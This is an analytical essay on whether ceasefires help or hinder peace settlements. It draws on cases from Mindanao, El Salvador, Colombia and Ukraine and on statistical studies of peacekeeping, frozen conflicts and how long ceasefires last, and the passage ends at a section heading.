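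A ceasefire can also free negotiators from having to deal with the latest attack. This eventually happened in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, where the government was fighting the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim separatist group. The two sides signed a ceasefire in July 1997, before they had agreed on what to negotiate. At first it probably took up more of their attention than it freed. Between late 1997 and 2000 they signed about thirty more security agreements, roughly half of them to stop local fighting, and made little progress on the political issues. But their ceasefire committees could deal directly with local commanders to stop a clash, without waiting for orders from Manila. By about 2011 only the most serious incidents reached the negotiators, who discussed them in small private meetings so that the main talks could continue.

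A ceasefire also tests whether leaders control their fighters. Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, points out that a mid-level commander who disagrees with an order to stop fighting can wreck the ceasefire, whereas one who disagrees with an order to keep fighting can do little to change the course of a war. If the ceasefire holds, the other side learns that the leaders can deliver what they promise. Many observers thought the Taliban were demonstrating this with their short ceasefire in February 2020, just before they signed an agreement with the United States. Eighteen months later they took Kabul by force, so evidence that leaders control their fighters is a poor guide to what the leaders intend.

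This complicates the argument that an early halt keeps the sides from learning what fighting would reveal. Sticher thinks bargaining theorists are wrong to treat a ceasefire only as an interruption in the flow of information, because it can reveal things that battles can't. She adds that fighting breeds hatred, which can make a deal harder to reach even as each side learns how strong the other is. She also argues that Werner and Yuen's study of ceasefires imposed by outsiders used the wrong test. It looked at whether the ceasefires lasted, but if the problem with them is that they leave the parties uncertain about each other's strength, it should have looked at whether the later peace agreements lasted.

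Keeping a ceasefire can build trust, because each side gives up chances to attack. But Clayton and colleagues note that most ceasefires involve some violations, and that a failed ceasefire may leave the parties more suspicious of each other than if they had never tried one.

Monitoring brings officers from both sides into regular contact. In Mindanao, the Philippine army appointed generals to chair its ceasefire committee so that the colonels commanding its brigades would take the committee seriously. The two sides later added a joint group to coordinate operations against criminals and militants in MILF areas, where an unannounced raid could easily have restarted the war. Malaysia led a team of international monitors from 2004. Monitoring can also begin before a ceasefire. UN human rights observers started work in El Salvador in July 1991, during the war, and both armies got used to dealing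 with the people who would later supervise its end.

### How the purpose changes as talks advance

Sticher treats a ceasefire as a bargaining tool, alongside fighting and negotiating. She argues that if the parties could stop fighting without affecting the terms they would get, they would have no reason to fight. Leaders therefore offer or refuse a ceasefire depending on how it would affect their bargaining position, and its purpose changes as the talks go on.

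Clayton and colleagues describe a common progression in the types of ceasefire that parties seek. Before talks begin, a side may want to regroup, or to find out whether the other is interested in negotiating, and a simple cessation of hostilities is enough for either purpose. Once serious talks are under way, the parties may want a monitored preliminary ceasefire, and in the final stage a definitive one. Some parties skip straight to the definitive ceasefire.

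President Juan Manuel Santos insisted that Colombia's army would keep fighting until there was a peace agreement, because many Colombians believed that the FARC had used a ceasefire during earlier talks to build up its forces. The FARC wanted a joint ceasefire but reluctantly gave way. It then declared six ceasefires of its own during the public talks, and mostly kept to them while the government continued its offensives. Two and a half years into those talks, Santos suspended air strikes. He resumed them a little over a month later, after the FARC broke its ceasefire, and suspended them again when the two sides agreed to speed up the talks and reduce the fighting.

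In the last year of Colombia's negotiations, hardly anyone died in fighting between the two sides. The parties agreed on two of the hardest issues, how to deal with war crimes (December 2015) and disarmament (June 2016), after most of the violence had stopped. Colombia is therefore weaker evidence for keeping up military pressure than the government's policy suggests.

### El Salvador and the ceasefire as a bargaining chip

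In El Salvador, the FMLN guerrillas refused to stop fighting. They believed that their November 1989 offensive had forced the government to negotiate, and they had a practical reason to fear a long pause. Many of their fighters were unpaid peasants who might have gone back to picking coffee within a couple of months. The FMLN also had secret units in the cities that it could not gather at an assembly point without exposing them.

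The government wanted the FMLN to renounce attacks affecting civilians before talks began. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, knew the FMLN would reject this as a precondition, so he suggested that the FMLN do it as a goodwill gesture to the UN Secretary-General. In March 1990 the FMLN suspended attacks on civilians and on economic targets such as power lines. In May the two sides agreed that political agreements would come first, followed by a monitored ceasefire during which they would negotiate how the FMLN would disarm and enter civilian life.

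They set 15 September 1990 as a target for the first stage. The United States treated it as a deadline and urged de Soto to denounce the FMLN if it did not stop fighting, but he refused. He and Owen Frazer write in *Ceasefires* that the American pressure only hardened the FMLN's position. De Soto is defending his own decisions here, but the FMLN did keep fighting, and in November it launched another offensive in which it used surface-to-air missiles.

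The breakthrough in April 1991 owed a lot to a legislative deadline unrelated to the fighting. Constitutional amendments needed the approval of two successive legislatures, and the current one's term expired on 30 April. If the parties missed that date, no amendment could take effect for another three years. On 27 April they agreed on changes that placed the armed forces under civilian control.

The ceasefire planned for the middle of the talks then became an obstacle. Nobody knew how long it would last or whether the second stage would succeed, so the FMLN wanted to keep its territory and go on recruiting and training. The government could not formally admit it had lost control of parts of the country. In September 1991 the parties dropped the idea and agreed to settle everything first, with a short, fixed-length ceasefire at the end. That made territory much easier to settle, because the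 guerrillas would hold their positions only until they disarmed. Even so, the final agreement called the guerrilla-held areas "conflict zones", and the parties kept the map secret.

The FMLN unilaterally stopped attacking on 14 November, partly because fighters did not want to be the last to die in a war that was nearly over. The parties signed the peace agreement on 16 January 1992, and the formal ceasefire began on 1 February. Even then, the FMLN kept some leverage by disarming in phases, each tied to steps by the government. It paused when the government fell behind on transferring land and dismissing officers.

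Luttwak could reasonably cite El Salvador, since the FMLN might have got much less if it had stopped fighting in 1990. But the phased disarmament suggests that a party can also keep its leverage without fighting, if it can halt its own concessions when the other side stops keeping its commitments.

### Mindanao and Myanmar

The comprehensive peace agreement in Mindanao came in March 2014, almost seventeen years after the ceasefire. Clayton and colleagues accept that the ceasefire may have lengthened the talks by making them less urgent. But the ceasefire broke down in three major rounds of fighting, and none of them brought a quick settlement. In 2000 President Joseph Estrada declared "all-out war" and captured the MILF's camps, displacing about 900,000 people. In 2003 the army attacked on the day government negotiators were due to present a draft peace proposal. Negotiations on the most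 contentious issues then moved very slowly for another seven years.

The third breakdown came in 2008, when the Supreme Court struck down an agreement on the land that the Muslim population claimed. That year the ceasefire committee recorded 218 clashes between government and MILF forces. It recorded 14 in 2010 and none from 2012 to 2014, when the two sides reached their main agreements. Constitutional limits on self-rule, opposition from neighbouring provinces and three changes of president between 1997 and 2014 explain much of the delay. The drop in clashes may have helped the two sides reach the final agreement, but it was also partly a result of progress in the talks.

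The ceasefire created a political problem because the government had to say which places were MILF camps in order to decide where it applied. The MILF listed 47, some of which included whole communities. When the government acknowledged seven of them, critics said it was giving away national territory. The dispute contributed to Estrada's decision to go to war.

In Myanmar the military began making ceasefires with ethnic armed groups in 1989, and most of them led to no serious political talks. The ceasefire with the Wa, who run their own territory on the Chinese border, left both them and the generals with little reason to negotiate further. The military could also use a ceasefire in one region to fight harder in another. After decades of such ceasefires, several groups refused to join a nationwide one unless the government made firmer political commitments. For the country as a whole, though,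 the main obstacle was that the military wanted to stay dominant, and it would presumably have resisted a settlement with or without ceasefires.

### What separates the cases

The conclusion to *Ceasefires* sorts its nine cases by whether the parties shared an interest in moving the talks forward and in stopping the violence.

| | Both sides want to stop or limit the violence | At least one side does not |
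|---|---|---|
| Both sides want the talks to advance | Talking without fighting: Mindanao, Sudan's north-south war | Talking while fighting: El Salvador, Colombia, Burundi |
| At least one side does not | Containing the fighting: Myanmar, local ceasefires in Syria | Unrestrained fighting: Bosnia, Darfur, Syria as a whole |

All the cases in the top row ended in a peace agreement. They generally involved a single, fairly cohesive armed group and outside powers that supported the talks or at least didn't obstruct them. In the bottom row, the armed groups were usually more divided and outside powers had conflicting aims.

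The editors think the side with more bargaining power usually decides whether talks take place during fighting. That side was the FMLN in El Salvador and the government in Colombia. Sudan fits less well, because its government had the military advantage but accepted a ceasefire under American pressure. A more accurate explanation may be that the side with more to lose from a pause resists it. The FMLN feared that its army would disperse, while Colombia's government feared that the FARC would recover.

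Outsiders do badly when they force a ceasefire on parties that don't want one. In Darfur, British and American deadlines produced agreements the parties had no real intention of carrying out. Bosnia is considered an exception; NATO used force there and then committed to enforcing the settlement for years.

Like ripeness, this reasoning risks being circular, because it is easy to say that the parties in Mindanao wanted a settlement once they have signed one. The editors admit that their scheme is much easier to apply in hindsight, and they offer it as an aid to analysis, not a set of instructions. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of a ceasefire from the effect of having one armed group instead of a dozen. Still, the comparison makes it hard to defend a general rule that a ceasefire should come early or late, since both orders have worked.

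### Ceasefire first or settlement first in Ukraine

Governments have argued since early 2025 over whether a ceasefire in the war between Russia and Ukraine should come before a peace agreement. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Vladimir Putin said he supported the idea in principle, but asked whether Ukraine would use the time to mobilise and rearm, and said that any ceasefire had to deal with the causes of the war. Donald Trump favoured a ceasefire until he met Putin in Alaska that August. He then said the two sides should go straight to a peace agreement.

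Ukraine still wants the fighting to stop before it negotiates over territory. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current front line and called it a "very big compromise", because it would leave Russian troops on Ukrainian land (Meduza, *Zelensky says Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the front line*, 2026). Russia holds about a fifth of the country and wants a deal to legitimise its control of four regions, including parts that it hasn't captured, according to *Zelensky Says He Is Making a ‘Very Big Compromise’ to Putin* (Cook, 2026). If Ukraine negotiated while the fighting continued, Russia could keep using the war to press for that land.

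Ukraine also has a legal and political reason for a ceasefire. A draft peace plan from December 2025 raised the possibility of a free economic zone in the part of Donbas that Ukraine holds, with both armies pulling back. Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* (2026) reports that Zelensky said this would need a referendum, which would in turn need a genuine ceasefire of at least 60 days. So even if the two sides negotiated a settlement first, the fighting would have to stop before Ukraine could approve this concession.

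The EU agrees that a ceasefire should come first, but Russia does not. Its spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October 2026 that "we do not want a ceasefire", according to Infokava's *Zelensky offers a ceasefire along the front line*. In the same article, Thomas Melia, a former American official, described Russia's position as refusing to stop shooting until it gets what it wants. This reasoning is close to the FMLN's, because a ceasefire would mean Russia giving up its main source of pressure before it got anything in return.

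Melia also warned that a ceasefire without international monitoring and penalties would give Russia time to rearm. This seriously weakens the ceasefire-first position, because Putin has ruled out foreign peacekeepers and said Russia would treat them as legitimate targets. The United States has suggested a security guarantee modelled on NATO's mutual-defence clause, but Zelensky says it is unclear how this would work without a full commitment from NATO (Báo Mới's *Tổng thống Zelensky chấp nhận đóng băng chiến tuyến* (2026)).

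The front line raises the same difficulty as the guerrilla zones in El Salvador. If a ceasefire comes first, both sides must accept a military line without agreeing that it is a border. Putin rejected demilitarised zones in November, telling American envoys that "there is only one line of demarcation: the state border" (Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire* (2026)). He offered only a short local truce to help civilians in the city of Kostyantynivka.

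Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claims that Russia and Ukraine came close to a halt along the front at the end of 2025, until a drone attack on one of Putin's residences destroyed Russia's trust. Ukraine denied making such an attack, and Lukashenko is Putin's ally, so his claim is weak evidence that Russia was ever ready to stop.

By early December 2026 there was still no ceasefire. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi in November had made no concrete progress on a settlement, though Trump said he thought Zelensky's offer was progress. His administration reportedly wants a deal by early January, but he denies having a deadline (Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня* (2026), citing the Financial Times).

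The civil-war cases suggest that Russia will keep refusing a ceasefire for as long as it expects the fighting to improve its terms. That expectation may be weakening, since Russia's advance slowed in 2026 and Zelensky says Ukraine retook more land in the autumn than Russia captured. But El Salvador and Colombia are only partly encouraging examples of talks during a war, because the rebels in both had given up on outright victory and could gain a place in politics by disarming. Russia is still demanding land that it would otherwise have to conquer.

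## Statistical evidence on whether halted wars are settled less often

The cases so far show how a halt in fighting can delay a settlement or help bring one about. Scholars study Cyprus because it never settled and El Salvador because it did, so these cases can't show which effect is more common. A better test would follow many wars month by month and compare the chance of a settlement during the fighting with the chance after it stopped. Nobody seems to have run that test on ceasefires themselves, and the closest substitute is a study of UN peacekeepers.

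### Peacekeepers and the chance of a settlement

*The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma* (Greig and Diehl, 2005) examines whether conflicts with a peacekeeping force reach peace agreements more or less often than conflicts without one. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether fighting resumed, and had treated a peace agreement as something that might help prevent it.

Halting a war could plausibly help or hinder a settlement. Optimists think that quiet makes talks easier, and that the arrival of a peacekeeping force suggests outsiders will also help pay for a settlement. Pessimists think that a halt makes deadlock bearable and denies the two sides what they would have learned from further fighting. Greig and Diehl write that if the pessimists are right, peacekeeping forces may be "little more than tourniquets that cannot be removed".

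They tested this on enduring rivalries (pairs of states that clash repeatedly over many years) between 1946 and 1996, and on 150 civil wars between 1946 and 1999. They divided both into months, which gave them 18,020 months of rivalry and 12,648 of civil war. UN peacekeepers were present in 10 of the rivalries and 22 of the civil wars.

Their model first estimates the chance that the parties hold talks, with or without a mediator, and then the chance that the talks succeed. Some invented numbers show why both stages matter. Suppose that, without peacekeepers, talks take place in 4% of months and 10% of rounds produce a full settlement. The chance of a settlement is then about 5% a year. If peacekeepers reduce the share of months with talks to 3% and the success rate to 5%, the yearly chance falls below 2%.

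The two stages also have to be in the same model. If peacekeepers led all but the keenest parties to stay away from talks, the few remaining talks would go unusually well. A researcher who looked only at those talks would wrongly credit the peacekeepers.

In wars between states, Greig and Diehl found that talks and full settlements were both less common when peacekeepers were present, as the pessimists expected. In civil wars they found no clear harm, and in one of their models peacekeeping was associated with more mediation, perhaps because the UN tends to send a mediator as well as troops. The difference may be because two states can stay on either side of a ceasefire line for decades, while a government and rebels who share a country usually have to decide sooner who will run it. But Transnistria is an exception, and the civil-war results may be too noisy to show an effect.

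Neither the pessimists' account nor the optimists' fits all the results. Peacekeeping that failed to stop the fighting was also associated with fewer talks. Pessimists argue that peacekeepers discourage talks by making deadlock comfortable, but a force that can't stop the fighting doesn't make deadlock comfortable. Optimists expect diplomacy to suffer when peacekeepers fail, but they also expect it to do well when peacekeepers succeed, and in conflicts between states it didn't.

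The simplest explanation for the whole pattern is a selection effect, in which the UN sends peacekeepers to disputes where the parties were unlikely to talk anyway. Alternatively, governments might put off talks because they expect the force to control the violence eventually, or outside diplomats might turn to other crises once the UN has taken one on. In either of the last two cases, peacekeepers would still delay settlements, but not by making it less harmful to wait.

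Greig and Diehl knew that the UN doesn't choose conflicts at random, so they also compared periods with and without peacekeepers within the same conflict. This comparison controls for obstacles that were there all along, such as an old ethnic hatred, but not for those that appeared at about the same time as the peacekeepers. In Cyprus, for instance, the UN force arrived just after power-sharing had collapsed, and that collapse could have made a settlement harder with or without the force.

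The number of months also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One month of a rivalry is usually much like the next, so for this question the sample is closer to ten than to 18,020. If 30% of such rivalries would settle without a UN force, and peacekeepers made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing one settlement or none among the ten.

The study also measures the effect of peacekeepers, not ceasefires. Its comparison group includes both months of fighting and months of ceasefire without UN troops. A freeze like the one in Nagorno-Karabakh, which had no peacekeepers until 2020, would belong to that group. If such freezes delay settlements too, the study underestimates the effect of a halt. The UN's tendency to take on hard conflicts would make the study overestimate it, and it isn't clear which error is larger. Overall, the study is decent evidence that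 peacekeepers don't speed up settlements between states, and weaker evidence that they delay them.

### Which wars get ceasefires, and when

Until recently, there was little data for studying ceasefires directly. In 2022, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University published a list of every ceasefire they could find in civil wars between 1989 and 2020. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts and 66 countries. The dataset includes everything from one side's verbal promise to detailed written agreements, and records each ceasefire's participants, type, purpose, coverage and end date.

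That is an average of about 20 ceasefires per conflict. Sudan had the most, with 169, followed by India with 167 and the Philippines with 157, according to *Examining why parties in conflict cease fighting* (2022), a summary from ETH Zurich. The parties to almost every civil war in the period stopped fighting at some point, if only briefly, so there are hardly any wars without ceasefires to compare the others with. The useful comparison is between different periods of the same war, which requires knowing what was happening when each ceasefire began.

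In *Costs and Cover*, Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) studied when leaders accept ceasefires. They compared each pair of opponents, a government and a rebel group, only with itself at other times, so lasting differences between wars could not distort the results. They expected leaders to accept a ceasefire when the fighting was doing them serious harm, or when something gave them political cover, such as a request from a mediator.

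Both ideas held up, the first better than the second. Peace Science Digest's *Costs and Considerations for Meaningful Ceasefires* reports that ceasefires became more likely as more soldiers and civilians died, somewhat more likely when a mediator was involved, and less likely when rebels deliberately attacked civilians. The chance of a ceasefire was high early in a conflict, dropped rapidly after about nine months and began rising again after about two and a half years. Ceasefires were more common around Christmas, but not around Eid al-Fitr. The ETH Zurich summary adds that a change of government makes a ceasefire more likely, though only for about a year.

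The evidence on foreign support is less clear. According to ETH Zurich, ceasefires are rarer while outsiders are helping the government, because the help lets it keep fighting. Peace Science Digest reports no evidence for this, and says that ceasefires were more likely when foreign governments helped the rebels, though there were few such cases. Applying either result to a patron like Russia in Transnistria would be unwise.

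These patterns matter because most of them would bias a simple comparison between months with a ceasefire and months without one.

| What goes with a ceasefire | Why it distorts the comparison | Effect on how ceasefires look |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator is already involved | A settlement was more likely anyway | Too helpful |
| A new government has come to power | It may want to end the war altogether | Too helpful |
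| The rebels are not attacking civilians | They are probably easier to settle with | Too helpful |
| The war has lasted a long time | Long wars collect more ceasefires | Too harmful |
| Outsiders are pressing hard because the war is intractable | A settlement was unlikely anyway | Too harmful |
| The fighting is unusually heavy | It may make the parties readier to settle, or more hostile | Unclear |

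The best-supported pattern is that ceasefires tend to come when fighting is heavy, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If Zartman is right about hurting stalemates, the parties tend to be close to serious talks already at that point, so the data will overstate how much ceasefires help. But Greig and Diehl cite a series of studies in which intense fighting made mediation less likely to succeed. If those studies are right, ceasefires tend to come at bad moments, and the data will understate their benefit.

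A finding that settlements usually follow ceasefires would therefore be weak evidence that ceasefires help, for much the same reason that Greig and Diehl's result is weak evidence that peacekeepers do harm. Comparing different periods of the same war solves only part of the problem. For example, a mediator who arrives in March may bring about a ceasefire in April and a peace agreement in June, and the ceasefire might have contributed nothing to the agreement.

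### The missing study of ceasefires and settlements

The ceasefire list doesn't directly show how many ceasefires led to a settlement. The Economist's *What Israel and Hamas can learn from past ceasefires* (2025) used the same data and found that roughly half of the ceasefires ended successfully or outlasted the study. A third failed because fighting resumed or a party withdrew. The rest never took effect, or ended in ways the researchers couldn't establish.

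The successful half includes ceasefires that gave way to a peace agreement and others that were still in force when the data end, as they would be in a frozen conflict. Many ceasefires were never meant to produce a settlement. The parties cited peace as a main reason for nearly 70% of all ceasefires, but a fifth were short pauses for humanitarian reasons, such as delivering aid or recovering bodies, and these pauses can succeed completely without bringing a settlement any closer.

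The result also depends on whether one counts ceasefires or wars. If a war has 20 ceasefires and then a peace agreement, only one ceasefire in 20 came immediately before a settlement, but the war as a whole had ceasefires and was settled. Both descriptions are accurate, so opponents and supporters of ceasefires could each cite the one that favors their view.

Very few researchers have tested whether ceasefires make peace agreements more or less likely. In *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (2022), Clayton, Nygård and colleagues described earlier research on ceasefires in civil wars as mostly case studies and practical guidance. Three years later, in the book *Ceasefires*, Clayton and colleagues still thought researchers had limited knowledge of how efforts to stop violence affect political talks. They based their own answer on nine cases rather than statistics. Armand and colleagues used a large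 sample of ceasefires, but they measured violence and economic recovery, not settlements. No large study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the effect on settlements.

A more encouraging finding for ceasefires, according to the ETH Zurich summary, is that a government that makes a ceasefire with one rebel group and keeps it is more likely to reach agreements with other groups in the same conflict. Corinne Bara, Clayton and others, who found this, attribute it to the government's reputation for keeping its word. This doesn't show that the government becomes more likely to settle with the first group, and governments that keep ceasefires may be the ones that wanted peace all along.

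A better study is now possible because Ari (2022) introduced a dataset of peace negotiations in civil conflicts from 1975 to 2013, which overlaps with the ceasefire list for 25 years. With both, a researcher could check for each pair of opponents whether talks became more frequent after a ceasefire took hold, and whether those talks produced agreements. The bias from mediators and new governments would remain, but the study would at least examine ceasefires directly.

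### How frozen conflicts have ended

A second, much smaller list covers halts that last. *The Frozen Conflict Dataset*, by Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues, lists 42 frozen conflicts between 1946 and 2011, using the definition by two of its authors, Smetana and Ludvík. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, where the team did the work, they started from standard lists of wars and dropped those with fewer than 500 battle deaths. Two people then independently judged what each dispute was about and whether it had ended.

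| Situation by 2011 | Between two states | Between a state and a de facto state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended peacefully | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Ended by force | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Withered | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Still unresolved | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 17 | 42 |

The freezes that ended peacefully lasted between 10 and 45 years, with a median of 24. More than half of the 23 still unresolved in 2011 had already lasted at least 33 years. Some of the others had begun too recently to have lasted long. Allowing for this, slightly more than half of all freezes last over 30 years.

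The 42 conflicts spent a combined total of about 1,120 years frozen. There were eleven peaceful endings in that time, a rate of about 1% a year. The rate was about 1.2% for conflicts between two states and about 0.6% for those with a de facto state. These rates are well below the 5% in the earlier hypothetical example of a ceasefire.

The table makes the list look much tidier than it is. The Korean War alone accounts for six of the 42 entries, because each pair of opponents has its own entry. Four of the eleven peaceful endings are China's reconciliations with Britain, Thailand, the United States and South Korea after that war. These mattered a great deal, but none of them settled who should govern Korea. The two American and British entries that ended by force both refer to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

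Some of the endings are also debatable:

- Iran and Iraq count as a peaceful ending in 2003, the year that a foreign invasion removed Iraq's government.
- Sudan's north-south conflict counts as a single freeze from 1972 to 2011 that ended peacefully, although a second civil war took up more than twenty of those years and killed a huge number of people.
- Aceh, in Indonesia, counts as having withered in 2005. But PRIO's *Ceasefires in the Time of COVID-19* describes a fairly quick success, in which rebels and government stopped fighting after the tsunami of December 2004 and signed a peace agreement within months.

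The larger problem is that the list includes a war only if it stayed unresolved after the fighting stopped. A ceasefire that leads to a settlement a few months later usually leaves no frozen conflict to record. Using these 42 cases to estimate how often halted wars settle is like estimating how fast people recover from flu by studying only patients who were still ill after a month. The list is good evidence that frozen conflicts tend to stay frozen, but it can't show how many ceasefires produce them.

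By 2011, 11 frozen conflicts had ended peacefully and only 4 through a return to decisive war. Since then, the conflict in Mindanao has ended peacefully and the one in Nagorno-Karabakh by force.

### How wars end when they are not frozen

Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how often ordinary wars are settled. The main source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts a conflict as active in any year with at least 25 battle deaths. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) sorts the endings of these active periods into six kinds: a peace agreement, a ceasefire, government victory, rebel victory, a drop in fighting to below 25 deaths a year, and the disappearance of one party.

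*How and When Armed Conflicts End*, the 2010 article by Joakim Kreutz that presented the data, found that about 58% of active periods in civil conflicts between 1946 and 1989 ended with one side winning, but only about 14% did between 1990 and 2005. In the later period, 18% ended in a peace agreement and 20% in a ceasefire. Nearly half ended in none of these ways, usually because the fighting died down.

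This fits poorly with Luttwak's expectation that an uninterrupted war will end in victory or in exhaustion that leads to a deal. He could reply that wars die down because the sides are exhausted. But the fighting in these wars stops without a settlement, and Kreutz notes that it may do so for various reasons, such as near-defeat, a switch to nonviolent methods or fighting among the rebels. So a war can remain unsettled even if nobody arranged a ceasefire.

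Kreutz's figures for 1990 to 2005 include 27 peace agreements, and about 30 to 50 civil conflicts were active in any one year. An active conflict therefore had a chance of roughly 3% to 6% a year of ending in a peace agreement, several times the rate for frozen conflicts.

The gap suggests that a halt delays settlement, but it probably greatly exaggerates any effect. The group of frozen conflicts leaves out halted wars that settled quickly. Most frozen conflicts are also about territory or the existence of a state, which are hard to share, while many civil wars are about who runs the government and can end with rebels joining it. And UCDP's standard for a peace agreement is fairly low, since the agreement needs to address only a central part of the dispute and doesn't have to last.

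The UCDP's coding rules blur the comparison further. When a more comprehensive agreement immediately follows a ceasefire, the UCDP records a peace agreement, so ceasefires that quickly lead to settlements aren't counted as ceasefires. When the agreement comes several years later, the UCDP still records a ceasefire, because it doesn't consider anything after the first inactive year. Both rules make ceasefires seem less likely to lead to settlements than they are. Wars that count as active may also include many ceasefires. The Philippine government and the MILF had a ceasefire on paper for most of their war, but any year with at least 25 deaths still counts as active.

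### Whether victories last longer than settlements

Even if halts prevent some victories, this harms peace only if victories last. Roy Licklider tested this in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995). Wagner had argued that victory destroys the loser's organisation, while a negotiated settlement leaves each side able to go back to war. Licklider found that about half of negotiated settlements were followed by new wars, compared with about 15% of military victories.

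The difference is large, but it depends on only 14 negotiated settlements. If half of 14 broke down, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The pattern also held only for wars over ethnic or religious identity. In those wars, Licklider found that genocide was more likely after a victory than after a settlement, and most people who ask for a settlement do not want a peace that lasts because the winners killed the losers.

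Monica Duffy Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) found that, among civil wars since 1940, war returned after about 6% of rebel victories, 17% of government victories, a little over a fifth of negotiated settlements and about a third of ceasefires or stalemates. The last group is the closest to what Luttwak was writing about, but it has only around a dozen cases. Toft's explanation for the difference between rebel victories and settlements is that victorious rebels have both the force to deter a new revolt and a reason to win over the public, while a settlement often offers benefits to each side without a credible threat to punish cheating.

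Other data are not fully consistent with these findings. Kreutz found that conflicts were less likely to recur after *government* victories, and that such results depend on how researchers define the end of a war. Estimates of the overall recurrence rate also differ. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, cites research that half of civil wars recur within five years, a much higher rate than any in Toft's figures. Researchers evidently disagree about when a war has ended and when a new war counts as a resumption of the old one.

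There is also a selection effect in which wars end in victory. A side that wins outright was often much stronger to begin with, so its opponent might have been unable to return to war however the war ended. Governments and rebels tend to negotiate when neither can win, and they are still fairly evenly matched afterwards. If they had kept fighting, the result might have been another ten years of stalemate rather than a lasting victory.

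Outsiders can't choose a victory over a ceasefire, because a war they leave alone may not end in victory. In Kreutz's data, victories were more common in short conflicts. A ceasefire in the tenth year of a war therefore rarely interrupts an imminent victory, but one in the first few weeks might, which is the situation Luttwak described in the Arab-Israeli war of 1948. The ETH Zurich researchers found that ceasefires are common in the first month of a civil war, so his concern may apply to a fair number of them. However, a quick victory may also mean that a strong army crushed a weak rebellion.

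## Statistical evidence on how long ceasefires last

Researchers know far more about how long ceasefires last than about whether they lead to a settlement. Most of their studies use survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The method can include ceasefires that were still holding when the data ended by counting each one as having lasted at least until then.

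These studies compare hazards, meaning the chance that a ceasefire ends in a given period, such as the next month, if it has held so far. A hazard ratio divides one group's hazard by another's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unmonitored ceasefires have a 10% chance of collapsing each month and monitored ones have a 5% chance. The hazard ratio for monitored ceasefires is then 0.5, and after a year 54% of them would still be in force, compared with 28% of the unmonitored ones. The most common method, the Cox model, allows the hazard to change over time but assumes that the ratio between the groups stays the same.

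### Ceasefires in civil wars

*The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (Clayton and Sticher, 2021) studies written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 and sorts them into bare cessations of hostilities, preliminary ceasefires and definitive ceasefires. Its main sample of 190 leaves out local and one-sided ceasefires, so it is a much more formal group than the 2,202 in the ETH/PRIO list. The paper counts a ceasefire as over once fighting between the parties has killed 25 people or the parties have replaced it with a new ceasefire.

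Sticher's doctoral thesis reports coefficients of −0.743 for preliminary ceasefires and −1.224 for definitive ones, relative to a bare cessation of hostilities. Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives hazard ratios of 0.48 and 0.29. So at any given time, a preliminary ceasefire was about half as likely to end as a bare cessation of hostilities, and a definitive one was less than a third as likely.

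But only 73 of the 147 endings involved a return to violence. In the other 74, the parties moved on to a new ceasefire, which may well have been progress. The table shows how the hazards change with the definition of "ending" and with other choices.

| Version of the analysis | Preliminary ceasefire's hazard, relative to a bare cessation of hostilities | Definitive ceasefire's hazard, relative to a bare cessation of hostilities |
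|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 48% | 29% |
| Only violence counts as an ending | 50% | 43% |
| First year only | 46% | 22% |
| No adjustment for violence in the previous month | 54% | 46% |

The figure for preliminary ceasefires barely changes, but the figure for definitive ceasefires ranges from 22% to 46%. When only violence counts as a failure, definitive ceasefires are no longer clearly more durable than preliminary ones. Sticher considers this measure unfair to definitive ceasefires, because a successful preliminary ceasefire is usually replaced by a definitive one and so leaves the data before it can fail. The objection is reasonable, but the violence-only measure is closer to what most people mean by a ceasefire failing.

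Ceasefires look much more fragile if a single battle death counts as ending them. By that standard, almost 70% of bare cessations of hostilities end within three months, as do 50% of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones. That standard is too strict for most purposes. For example, the Colombian government and the FARC agreed to scale down the fighting in July 2015, and a soldier died in a clash less than two weeks later. But by the end of November 2016, the two sides had signed a peace agreement, and only four more people had died in battles between them.

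Each additional pair of opponents in a conflict raised the hazard of a ceasefire ending by about 44%, which fits the better record of talks with a single armed group. The hazard was also about 64% higher if the same conflict had already had a bare cessation of hostilities. This may be because failed truces cause distrust, or because the wars that are hardest to end have more of them.

### Ceasefires between states

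The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna did the most influential work on ceasefires between states. She followed 48 ceasefires from 1946 onwards and measured how long it took the same two countries to go to war again. She controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder regardless of an agreement's terms, such as how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and the two countries' relative strength.

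Fortna found that ceasefires with stronger terms lasted longer. The provisions that helped included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes. Demilitarized zones may help because an army that has to cross one loses some of the surprise, and everyone can see who crossed it. An outside guarantee raises the losses an attacker can expect, and a joint commission lets officers complain about a shooting before anyone retaliates.

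*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) examined peacekeepers in more detail and found that peace between two states lasted substantially longer with them than without them. In 2021 Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna reviewed the later statistical research, most of it on civil wars. They concluded that peacekeeping greatly prolongs peace after a war and greatly reduces deaths during one.

### Ceasefires made under outside pressure

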